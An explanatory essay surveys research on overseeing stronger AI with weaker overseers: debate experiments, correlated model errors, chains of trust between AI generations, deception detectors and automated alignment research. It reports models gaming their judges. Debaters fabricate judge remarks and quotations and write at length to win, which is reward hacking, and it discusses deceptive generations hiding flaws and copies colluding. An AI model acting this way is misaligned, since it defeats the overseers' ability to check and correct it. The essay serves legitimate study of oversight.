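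For an honest prover to succeed, its argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an honest argument has a thousand steps that must all be true. Bob could give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. The error in any one step would be too small for Alice to expose, but Bob would expect one of the thousand to be false, so Alice would lose although she was right. The method rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, so instability makes it miss useful answers without making it accept false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a reasonable assumption where the steps depend on people's rough judgements, but it could exclude much of the careful reasoning for which people would want a superintelligence.

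The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and corrected. The corrected result still concerns debaters who have settled into their best strategies, and it takes the judge's answers as the standard of truth. Training may not produce those strategies, and people make systematic mistakes that a debater could learn to exploit. Only experiments can show how much these two problems matter.

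### Debates with human and model judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues unopposed for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates about a text that only the debaters could read, and found that debate helped weaker judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question on their own.

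*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains from debate came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. Quoting a passage the judge can't see is useful but easier than exposing a flaw in reasoning the judge can see but can't follow. A judge of a superintelligence's argument would often be faced with reasoning it can't follow.

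More recent studies with human judges found that debate helped, though not by much. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, about which many already had firm opinions. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, the human judges were 70.1% accurate, and AI models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate.

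*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports on 507 people who judged statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Guessing would give 50%, so the debates mostly corrected people who had started out misled, and many judges were still wrong afterward. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the experimenters combined several people's answers to the same question in a weighted vote.

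Debate helped model judges much less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may have been chance. These models already knew many of the answers, so debate had less room to help them.

Rhetoric can also sway the judge of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the experimenters rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to information from early in the debate. Overall, the rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used these devices, whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to show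 an effect for any one device. Of the rewritten debates, it included only those that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But developers who train debaters to win would also select for effective rhetoric.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model judge. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and on visual logic puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and the judge then decided whether the solution was right. They scored the judges out of 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. For example, the gain was 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. The other two pairings showed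 no benefit.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues admit that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so most of the benefit came from a single criticism. The theory, by contrast, relies on many turns to let a weak judge settle hard questions.

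Even where debate works now, it may fail when the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees is larger. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### When the debaters learn to fool the judge

Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single debate does, because a model learns whatever earns a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. They used mathematics problems with known answers but withheld the answers from the judge, a weaker model that did not change during training.

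In the baseline, the model wrote solutions in the role of Alice, and its reward was the share of eight verdicts that went in its favour. It soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. It began adding fake remarks from the judge or a critic to its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

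In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised Alice's solutions and was rewarded more when the judge rejected them. With Bob's criticism, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model that learned directly from the correct answers. The gain over the baseline is small, but accuracy with debate stayed near its peak while the baseline's fell. That stability would be valuable because people who cannot check the answers would not know when to stop training.

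Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early trials he won almost every time by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited his criticisms to 150 words. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. They also used the real answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. These results are evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with judges like these. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit current judges unless developers restrict the debaters.

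They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and found that training overrode the instruction because correct answers won more debates. The result is encouraging for careless or badly instructed systems, but it shows less about a deceptive system, which would also give correct answers as long as they earned rewards.

Companies may not yet rely on any of these oversight methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production.

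### How alike the models' mistakes are

Debaters are often copies of one model, and the judge may come from the same company, so a debate may be far from an independent check.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. In outline, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

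Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than they would if their mistakes were unrelated, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chooses and how confident it is.

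Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that models from different developers were more similar the more accurate they were. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. So as models improve and their remaining errors become harder for people to find, other models may also become less likely to find them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by looking only at questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of tests with four possible answers per question, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

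Some of that agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and still found more shared errors among 38 models than chance would explain. They also measured how different the models were by testing how well their writing compressed together, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed as one. The most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs, so choosing models that differ from one another can reduce the problem.

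Models' errors also overlap in forecasting and estimation, not just on multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of quantities on four sets of questions. Errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from two different models. A different model therefore adds more information than a second copy does, but much less than an independent source would.

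These figures partly overstate the difficulty for debate, because they compare models that answer the same question separately, whereas a critic sees a finished answer and is rewarded for finding fault with it. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice and Bob were the same model, yet Bob found steps that Alice had skipped. But the figures are also too reassuring, because they count only honest mistakes. Copies of a misaligned model might also collude, leaving each other's lies unchallenged because they share aims.

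### The Godzilla objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to using one powerful AI to restrain another. He calls such plans "Godzilla strategies" because they resemble asking Godzilla to defend Tokyo against a bigger monster. He argues that Tokyo's mayor should refuse even if the planners have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of, because the plan depends on everything going right and something nobody foresaw will go wrong, leaving at least one monster loose in the city. Wentworth worries that studying the known ways debate can fail gives people the false impression that fixing them all would make the plan safe.

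Elasky and colleagues' findings support part of the comparison. If a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at spotting errors, people overseeing a superintelligence would need a critic far more capable than themselves, which they would have similar reasons to distrust. The comparison is weaker on the damage a critic can do. A critic only has to produce text, so its makers can deny it any other way to act, while Godzilla has to be in the city to fight. The critic's text could still mislead the judge, but a wrong verdict in one training debate does much less harm than a wrong verdict on whether to release a superintelligence.

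Critics of Wentworth reply that engineers routinely build reliable things from unreliable parts. Computer memory corrects its own errors, and data centres keep several copies of a file in case a disk fails. People could similarly surround an AI system with many safeguards that each catch only some failures. If the safeguards' own failures are not perfectly correlated, adding another makes it less likely that they will all fail together. Wentworth answers that error correction depends on a mathematical theory, which engineers use to work out which errors a code will catch, and that alignment has no such theory. He adds that another safeguard helps only if it cannot itself cause a failure.

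Wentworth has the stronger case when the safeguards are alike. Hardware faults are mostly random, but a capable adversary would look for a weakness that all the safeguards share, and similar models are likely to share some. The reply is much more convincing when the safeguards work in different ways. A debate, a strict limit on which computers the system can reach, and a measurement of its network are unlikely to have the same weakness, though people would still have to guess how often each fails.

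Others point out that weaker groups often benefit when stronger ones compete for their favour, as customers do when companies compete and voters do when political parties compete. Dividing the same computing power between two rival systems need not be more dangerous than giving it all to one, and it lets people side with whichever is more helpful. This works as long as people's choices matter to the rivals. Those choices matter during training, when the judge's verdict decides the reward, but afterwards they matter only while people can still replace the systems.

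Wentworth accepts that a plan of this kind might work if people had very good interpretability, meaning tools for understanding what happens inside a network. But he thinks the success would come almost entirely from those tools, so people could do about as well without the second AI. This is persuasive if the tools let people read a system's aims directly. With weaker tools, people might have millions of measurements without knowing which ones mattered, and a critic could direct them to the few that bear on a disputed claim. Those measurements would also let people settle the debate with evidence that neither side could easily fake, though the verdict about the system's aims could be no more reliable than the measurements.

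## Passing trust from weaker systems to stronger ones

A critic good enough to find a superintelligence's mistakes would itself be too capable for people to check. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by keeping the capability gap between each overseer and the system it oversees small. In this approach, called bootstrapping oversight, people would check a system slightly more capable than themselves, and each generation of AI systems would then check or align a slightly more capable one, until the chain reached a superintelligence.

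The argument for it has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. The first system is trustworthy.
2. If a system is trustworthy, so is the successor it vouches for.
3. Every system in the chain is therefore trustworthy.

In a mathematical proof by induction, the step from each case to the next holds without exception, so the chain can be any length. An AI system can usually only collect evidence about its successor, partly because, by Löb's theorem, it can't prove in general that the successor's reasoning is correct. Some doubt therefore remains at each step, and researchers disagree about whether it accumulates along the chain.

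### Chains and amplification

Stuart Armstrong described such a chain in his 2007 paper "Chaining God". People are at the bottom and an AI of godlike ability is at the top. Each AI in between is close enough in ability to the next one up to judge whether that AI is trustworthy, so people have to assess only the first. The superintelligence at the top does not vouch for itself, which removes the most obvious circularity from Good's proposal. But reports about it reach people only through every AI in between, so a single dishonest AI could pass down a false one. The chain also needs an AI at every level of ability, and a new training method might skip several levels at once.

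Paul Christiano's iterated amplification tries to avoid having a weaker party judge a stronger one. It works in rounds:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers.
2. Developers train a new model to give the same answers directly, without the splitting.
3. The person starts again with copies of the new model.

As overseer, the person and the copies together should remain more capable than the model they are training. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the idea on simple algorithmic problems, with a short program in place of the person. One problem was to find where an item ends up after a long series of identical shuffles. To find its place after 64 shuffles, the program could use the copies to find its place after 32, then to find where an item starting there would be after 32 more. The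 models learned to solve these problems about as well as models trained on the correct answers. But the experimenters already knew a rule for splitting each problem, and nobody has such a rule for deciding whether an AI system is safe.

### Passing the buck

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer argued that people in his field should aim to hand their work over to AI systems safely and let those systems work out how to align a superintelligence. By his definition, a company has "passed the buck" once AI systems do most of its AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. A company could reach that point before anyone decides to. If its AI agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, they do about 5,000 working days of research in that time, and human approval of the results is a formality.

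Clymer describes three ways to pass trust to stronger systems. People could build a system that completes all the remaining work on a safe superintelligence, or one that only has to build a more capable successor and hand over to it. They could also build an adviser and ask it whether they should trust it with either job. The adviser's answer alone would amount to vouching for itself, so it would be stronger evidence if it came with experiments that people could repeat. Clymer would rather combine the three, because people who relied only on the adviser would not know what it should have considered.

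He tries to show only that handing over to AI agents can be safer than keeping people in charge, not that it is safe. People leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms. On his account, handing over is an improvement if the agents are more capable than the people they replace and more trustworthy, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear to be in tests. He expects capability to be easier to check. Developers could, for example, remove all 2024 AI safety research from a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. The comparison with people is fair, but a company could meet this standard even if both options were very dangerous.

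Clymer's induction starts with agents that behave well and are not hiding any misalignment. Behaving well includes trying to keep behaving well, so these agents would question one another, look for changes in one another's aims, and make their safety tests harder as their work became harder. If they do this as well as people would have, replacing the people adds no risk at the first step, and the same argument then applies to the next step.

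The agents must also be unlikely to fail together. Clymer imagines a philosophical idea spreading like a virus through a population of identical agents and changing their values, even though a person outside the group might have noticed and stopped it. He therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than with human failures. This is hard to achieve because even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Developers could train the agents on different data, but a shared base model would limit how different they can become.

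Clymer gave a shorter version in reply to Yudkowsky, who had asked in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies* how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to report good ones. Suppose a model faithfully imitates Yudkowsky working on a problem for three months. Several copies of it could build and check a model that imitates him working for six months, and so on. Ten doublings would extend the time to 256 years, without any model having to judge a successor that differs greatly from itself.

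Clymer accepts that people could not control the models at the end of this chain, where control means restricting a system's options so that it cannot act unsafely. Control is lost along the way because a model can control its successor while the successor does short tasks, but must then trust it to build the next model. He argues that trust is kept, so the people at the start can rely on the last model even though it could act unsafely. If he is right, testing what the systems are able to do cannot settle whether the chain is safe, because its safety depends on what each generation is trying to do, which is much harder to observe.

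### Compounding and repair

Some invented figures show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose, as an illustration, that an aligned generation has a 95% chance of producing an aligned successor, and that a flawed generation never produces one. The chance that the chain is still aligned after n steps is

0.95ⁿ,

which is about 60% after ten steps and 8% after fifty. To have a 95% chance of surviving ten steps, the chain would need a chance of about 99.5% at each.

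This assumes that the steps fail independently. If they share causes of failure, the whole chain is more likely to succeed than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, where one method either works at every step or fails at the first, the chance that all ten steps succeed is still 95%. Shared causes of failure weaken a set of safeguards, but in a chain they make the later steps more likely to succeed if the first ones have.

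The formula also assumes that nobody corrects flaws. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A small change in the agents' work may push the ball up the side, but it rolls back as the agents find and repair what the change broke. A large enough push would send it over the edge. Clymer does not claim to know whether alignment behaves this way, but he argues that AI agents could investigate the question as well as people could.

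Now suppose that flaws still arise in 5% of steps from an aligned generation, but that half of all flawed generations have an aligned successor, because an earlier system notices the flaw or the flawed one reports it. Let a be the long-run share of aligned generations. That share is steady when as many generations go wrong as come right:

0.05 × a = 0.5 × (1 − a), so a = 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%.

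The share stays at 91% however long the chain becomes. Repair therefore matters more than a low error rate. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the long-run share would still be about 83%, but without repair even a 1% error rate would eventually bring the share close to zero.

A deceptive generation would hide its flaw and build a successor that shared its aims. If every flaw were of this kind, the chance of repair would be zero and the chain would decay as before. The chain still decays if only a few flaws are of this kind. Suppose one flaw in five stays hidden permanently and half of the others are still repaired at each step. The chance that a given generation is aligned is then about 84% after ten steps, but only about 36% after a hundred. Making hidden flaws rare may therefore be enough for a short chain, but a long one needs some way to find them.

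The 91% figure means that about one generation in eleven is flawed, and the calculation also depends on someone being able to fix the problem after each flawed generation. That is a reasonable assumption for a clumsy research assistant, but a flawed superintelligence might need only one generation to do something irreversible.

### The basin of good deference

Ryan Greenblatt makes the most careful case for repair in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from misaligned AI. To defer to an AI is to rely on its work or judgement where people can no longer check it. Greenblatt has in mind AIs that do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers, and make the strategic decisions. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a range of starting points from which AIs would make each later generation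 more aligned, wiser and more competent. The first AIs would only have to be good enough to start inside the basin.

According to an older idea, the basin of corrigibility, an AI willing to accept correction would help its makers correct it further. Greenblatt thinks willingness is not enough, and that the AIs must also work hard and honestly on long, confusing problems where nobody can check the answers, and have good judgement where experience gives little feedback. They must also stay answerable to some group of people, avoid seizing power, and decide when to improve safety and when to increase capability. The chance of repair in the calculation therefore depends on how good the present generation is, because a slightly flawed one repairs most of its flaws, while one outside the basin makes things worse.

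The AIs also have to do this quickly enough, because rival developers, hostile states or terrorists might cause a disaster while the AIs are still improving themselves. Greenblatt calls the extra effort needed to stay in the basin a tax, and compares it with the effort needed to increase capability. The tax might be negligible, or safety might take ten times as much work as capability. The AIs could do more of this work if they gained time, for example by negotiating with competitors or publishing alignment methods that others could use.

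Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks that given a good start, the AIs have "a pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing these risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to get into. He thinks the more plausible worry is that getting in is very hard. He also warns that deferring to the AIs in a rush would carry huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better.

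His largest assumption is that the first AIs are not deceptive. He says deception is a large part of the difficulty, but mostly sets it aside to study the rest. He also sets aside anything else that would make behavioural tests very misleading, including evaluation awareness. The 90% is therefore not a forecast that the plan will work. If, for illustration, there were a 70% chance that the first AIs were not deceptive and, given that, a 60% chance that they were good enough to be in the basin, the overall chance would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 38%.

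One of Greenblatt's recommendations follows from this weakness. He would hand the work over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than it requires, and whose thinking is no better than that of the best human experts, though they might run more than 30 times faster than people. Less capable systems are less likely to be deceptive, easier to oversee and less able to take over. People could also keep some of the work, such as strategy, until later AIs were good enough at it. Starting this way makes the first step of the induction easier to check, but the later steps still extend trust to systems that nobody could have checked directly.

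### The ladder of cleverer people

Yudkowsky compared Clymer's plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. In this comparison, the people with an IQ of 60 end up "genuinely in charge" of a government that reports to them honestly. Clymer replied that the description would be right with "creating" in place of "controlling".

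The comparison makes the scheme sound absurd, which is partly fair, because each group in the ladder would depend on the one above to explain things it could not follow, and anyone in the middle could exploit this. But people do employ others who are cleverer than they are. Shareholders employ executives and patients employ surgeons, with help from courts, rivals and public records that do not depend on the expert's honesty. Clymer's change of verb also matters, because the builders of an AI system at least try to choose its aims, while nobody chooses the aims of the person they hire. His scheme therefore depends on how well the builders succeed, which the ladder does not show.

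Yudkowsky's main objection was that developers can train a model to produce a solution if they can recognise one, but otherwise they will reward whatever looks right to them, and the model will learn to exploit their mistakes. He gave the example of a foundation that wants an AI to tell it that its forecasts about AI are groundless, but whose own judges keep giving prizes to reassuring essays. He suspected that Clymer's long argument was like a design for a perpetual motion machine, with so many parts that its inventor had lost track of where it violated the laws of physics. He later clarified that he was asking what the plan was, not claiming that the task was impossible.

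Clymer answered that developers would train the AI to revise its views in response to evidence as sensibly as the most sensible people do, rather than to repeat the developers' present views. They would then let it work for much longer than they could. This is a better training target because people can often recognise careful reasoning on a question whose answer they do not know. But they can be wrong about what careful reasoning looks like, and a model could learn to produce reasoning that only looks careful.

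Yudkowsky also doubted the first step. He thought a model trained to imitate him successfully would become dangerous, because he expects a mind at that level to start reflecting on itself. Clymer said he would not be surprised if that happened by default. He thinks people mostly need to prevent it in the earliest models, and later models would prevent it in their own successors. Both think the outcome depends on the first system, but they disagree about whether people can learn to make it honest.

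### After a detector finds deception

Clymer thought that developers might detect a model that planned to behave well only until it was given the job of building its successor. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where they were arguing, asked what the developers would do next, and said that every plan he had seen failed at this point. The developers could train the model until the detector stopped reacting, but the training might teach the model to hide its plan instead of giving it up, and the detector would show the same result in both cases.

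Clymer suggested using a second detector to check whether training against the first had worked. Habryka objected that developers mostly would not know whether they had made progress or just trained away the signal, and he sees this as close to the whole alignment problem. He accepted that some trial and error might work, but only if developers constantly suspected that they were fooling themselves.

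Another participant proposed that developers should never train against the detector. If it flags a model, they should discard that model and train a new one by a different method. Suppose half of all training methods produce a deceptive model, and the detector flags 80% of deceptive models and no honest ones. Of every 100 models, 50 honest ones and 10 deceptive ones pass, so a model that passes has an 83% chance of being honest. Discarding more models does not lower that figure as long as developers choose each new method without regard to earlier results. If 90% of methods produced deceptive models, the figure would be only 36%.

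In practice, developers would learn from their failures and choose methods more likely to pass, which also selects for whatever the detector misses. A critic in the discussion compared this to evolution, which is slower than direct training but can produce the same result. The proposal is still better than training against the detector, because it keeps the detector useful for longer. But it is expensive, since each discarded model may have required a full training run, and a company in a race would be tempted to repair the model it already had.

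### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

John Wentworth objected to the step in which several three-month models do the work of a six-month one, because some calculations have to happen in order and adding workers cannot shorten them much. Having the models work one after another does not fully solve this, since each would have to fit everything it had understood into a limited message to the next. He added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this experiment years before and that "it did not work at all".

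Developers could avoid the difficulty by splitting the work into pieces so small that anyone could do them. Wentworth replies that the safety of the pieces would then be weak evidence that the whole is safe. Similarly, he knows how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, and how to program that processor to train a neural network, but not what goes on inside the trained network. Combining agents that are harmless on their own can also be unsafe. If one agent can read confidential files but send nothing, and another can send messages but has nothing confidential to send, together they can leak the files.

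In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) claims to prove formally that safe parts can form an unsafe whole when a capability requires several others at once, as the leak does, and extends the analysis to groups of agents. Even if the proof holds, a particular system may still be safe, and engineers who know how its parts interact can often check. Amplification is harder to check because its parts would be pieces of reasoning, and nobody has listed the ways in which harmless pieces of reasoning can combine into a harmful plan.

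Clymer conceded that his scheme of many copies was probably far from the best and said he had used it to make the argument concrete. He expects developers to train the first successors mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, then use human help to adjust them for harder tasks. Wentworth asked why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to judging whether the next generation is safe, which can't be checked that way. Clymer again answered that it should if the model is not deceptive and has learned to reason as people do, a claim that experiments can partly test.

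### Weak supervisors and nested oversight

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what a strong model learns from a weak teacher. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the result as

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the large model's score when it learns from correct answers. A teacher scoring 60%, a student scoring 75% and a ceiling of 90% would give a half.

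The students regularly did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered roughly half the gap with a GPT-2-level teacher, and nearly 80% when the training also favored its own confident answers over the teacher's. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment needs. Using a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles but much less on the other tasks.

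These models are now several generations old, but the main reason for caution has not changed. The large model probably did well because it had already learned the tasks from its original training data, and the weak labels only showed it which task was wanted. It may not have a similar store of correct answers about how to control a superintelligence. It also had no aim of its own that conflicted with the teacher's. (Whether AI systems can improve these methods by themselves is a matter for the next section.)

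In 2024, Wenkai Yang and colleagues used weak teachers to train strong models, while also rewarding the strong models for something that competed with the main goal. In every setting they tried, the students went wrong mainly on questions their teachers did not understand, and the problem became worse as the gap between student and teacher grew. Putting a model of intermediate size between the two reduced the problem somewhat. This gives some support to using small steps, but also suggests that small steps do not remove the tendency to misbehave where nobody can see it.

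A flaw can also pass down a chain in data that looks harmless. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like owls too, although the lists did not mention them. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. An overseer could therefore read everything one generation wrote for the next without finding the flaw. Changing base models from time to time would make the flaw less likely to spread down the chain.

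The most direct study of such a chain, which Joshua Engels and colleagues called nested scalable oversight, appeared in 2025. It compared four oversight games and found that debate did best. In each game, a weaker overseer tries to stop a stronger opponent. In Mafia, the opponent hides its role among the other players, and in Backdoor Code it hides a vulnerability in a program. The other two games are Debate and a simulated conflict called Wargames. The researchers measured ability in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player is expected to score ten times as much as the weaker one.

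"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fitted curves to the results of four games and used them to calculate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

More steps do not always help, because adding a step makes each contest easier but also adds another chance to fail. The table shows this for a simplified, invented game in which a total gap of 400 points is divided equally among the steps and the overseer has to win every contest. The rules give the overseer no advantage in the middle column and an advantage worth 400 points in the last column.

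| Number of steps | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% |

An overseer with no advantage has only even odds against an equally strong opponent, so splitting the capability gap into smaller steps makes the whole chain more likely to fail. If the form of oversight favours the overseer, a few steps help, but too many do harm. A chain therefore needs oversight of this kind, which may be why Debate did best. The calculation by Engels and colleagues does not allow for repair, so it is pessimistic if people can recover from a failure. It is optimistic if real systems would look for weaknesses that these games did not contain. Either way, a success rate near 50% would be far too low for a superintelligence.

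### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In Clymer's chain, people give up control at each step, but they might still make the important decisions. In March 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when the systems decide in practice, even if a person formally approves the result. A programmer who lets an AI write most of his code has handed over some trust, since it could insert a security flaw that he would miss. If he also accepts whatever design it proposes, he has handed over decisions.

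On a larger scale, an AI company might use a system to write its security software and build its next model while executives approved every plan. The executives would seem to be in charge, but the system would be able to take over. Kokotajlo introduced the distinction partly to answer people who argue that nobody has handed anything over because a human still makes the decisions.

An honest and obedient system might also be a poor choice of decision-maker. Kokotajlo compares this to a charity choosing a chief executive. A candidate who would never deceive the board might still take more risks than the board wanted or lead the charity in a direction the board did not intend. Good's condition is mainly for handing over trust, and it does not require anyone to let the machine decide what the control is for.

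Kokotajlo expects, though not confidently, that the most powerful developers will hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, when people mostly slow things down. Greenblatt, whose version of deference hands over nearly all safety decisions inside an AI company, replied that handing over trust could make sense even with a serious chance that the AIs were deceptive, if the alternatives were worse. That position is coherent for someone facing a war or a reckless rival, but it also gives any company in a race an excuse, because the company itself would judge how bad the alternatives were.

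Another reader objected that handing over trust is too vague to count as an event. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust to them. He preferred to ask how much oversight remains, how many checks there are, and whether power lies with one AI or several that compete. These questions are easier to answer. They also fit the arithmetic better, because the answers affect how likely it is that someone will notice a flawed generation and still be able to replace it.

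People might later want to take back authority over decisions they had delegated to AIs, and some proposals expect the AIs themselves to return it. To be ready for this, people would have to keep doing some of the work themselves, even when it seemed a waste of time, as well as keep human institutions in place. A person learns to judge difficult work by doing it, and staff who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to produce their own. If the AIs perform well, nobody will notice the loss until people need that ability.

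## Letting AI systems do the alignment research

In practice, people can keep using their own judgement by assessing research done by AI systems while they still understand it. I. J. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. AI companies are now trying something less demanding. They have AI systems research how to control and align AI, and people decide whether the research is sound. This doesn't require anyone to take a system's word for its own safety, but people must be able to tell good research from bad.

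### A researcher before a superintelligence

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed first building a "minimum viable product" for alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this product as AI labour that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People would have to align only this AI researcher by themselves, and it would then help them align more capable systems.

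Carlsmith reasons that an AI alignment researcher is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and that people might be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. He also expects this route to be faster. Human researchers are slow and scarce, so if AI systems speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, it will fall behind.

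He also expects AI systems capable of this research to exist before people lose control. A system that could escape human control could probably also do expert alignment research, and it would eventually need to, because it would have to align its own successors. The difficulty is getting good work out of such a system safely. In Carlsmith's plan, the system can work under human supervision, so the plan does not require the full deference that Greenblatt and Clymer discuss.

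Companies already use models in this way, though it is hard to establish how much of the work the models do. Anthropic wrote in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that frontier models were contributing to the development of their successors and generating vast amounts of code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cited its own evidence that surveys of the kind Anthropic used rarely get calibrated answers, meaning answers that are right as often as respondents expect. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

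### Judging the work and judging the worker

Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the text or find out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation, and notes that people usually combine them.

Examining the output may not be enough to judge an AI system's alignment research, even if human researchers could solve the alignment problem by themselves and so could recognise a solution. Carlsmith points out that when researchers judge one another's work, they usually also have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research and not just trying to please them. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI system, so people have to examine its output more strictly. People also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, which suggests that their judgement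 of output is weak to begin with.

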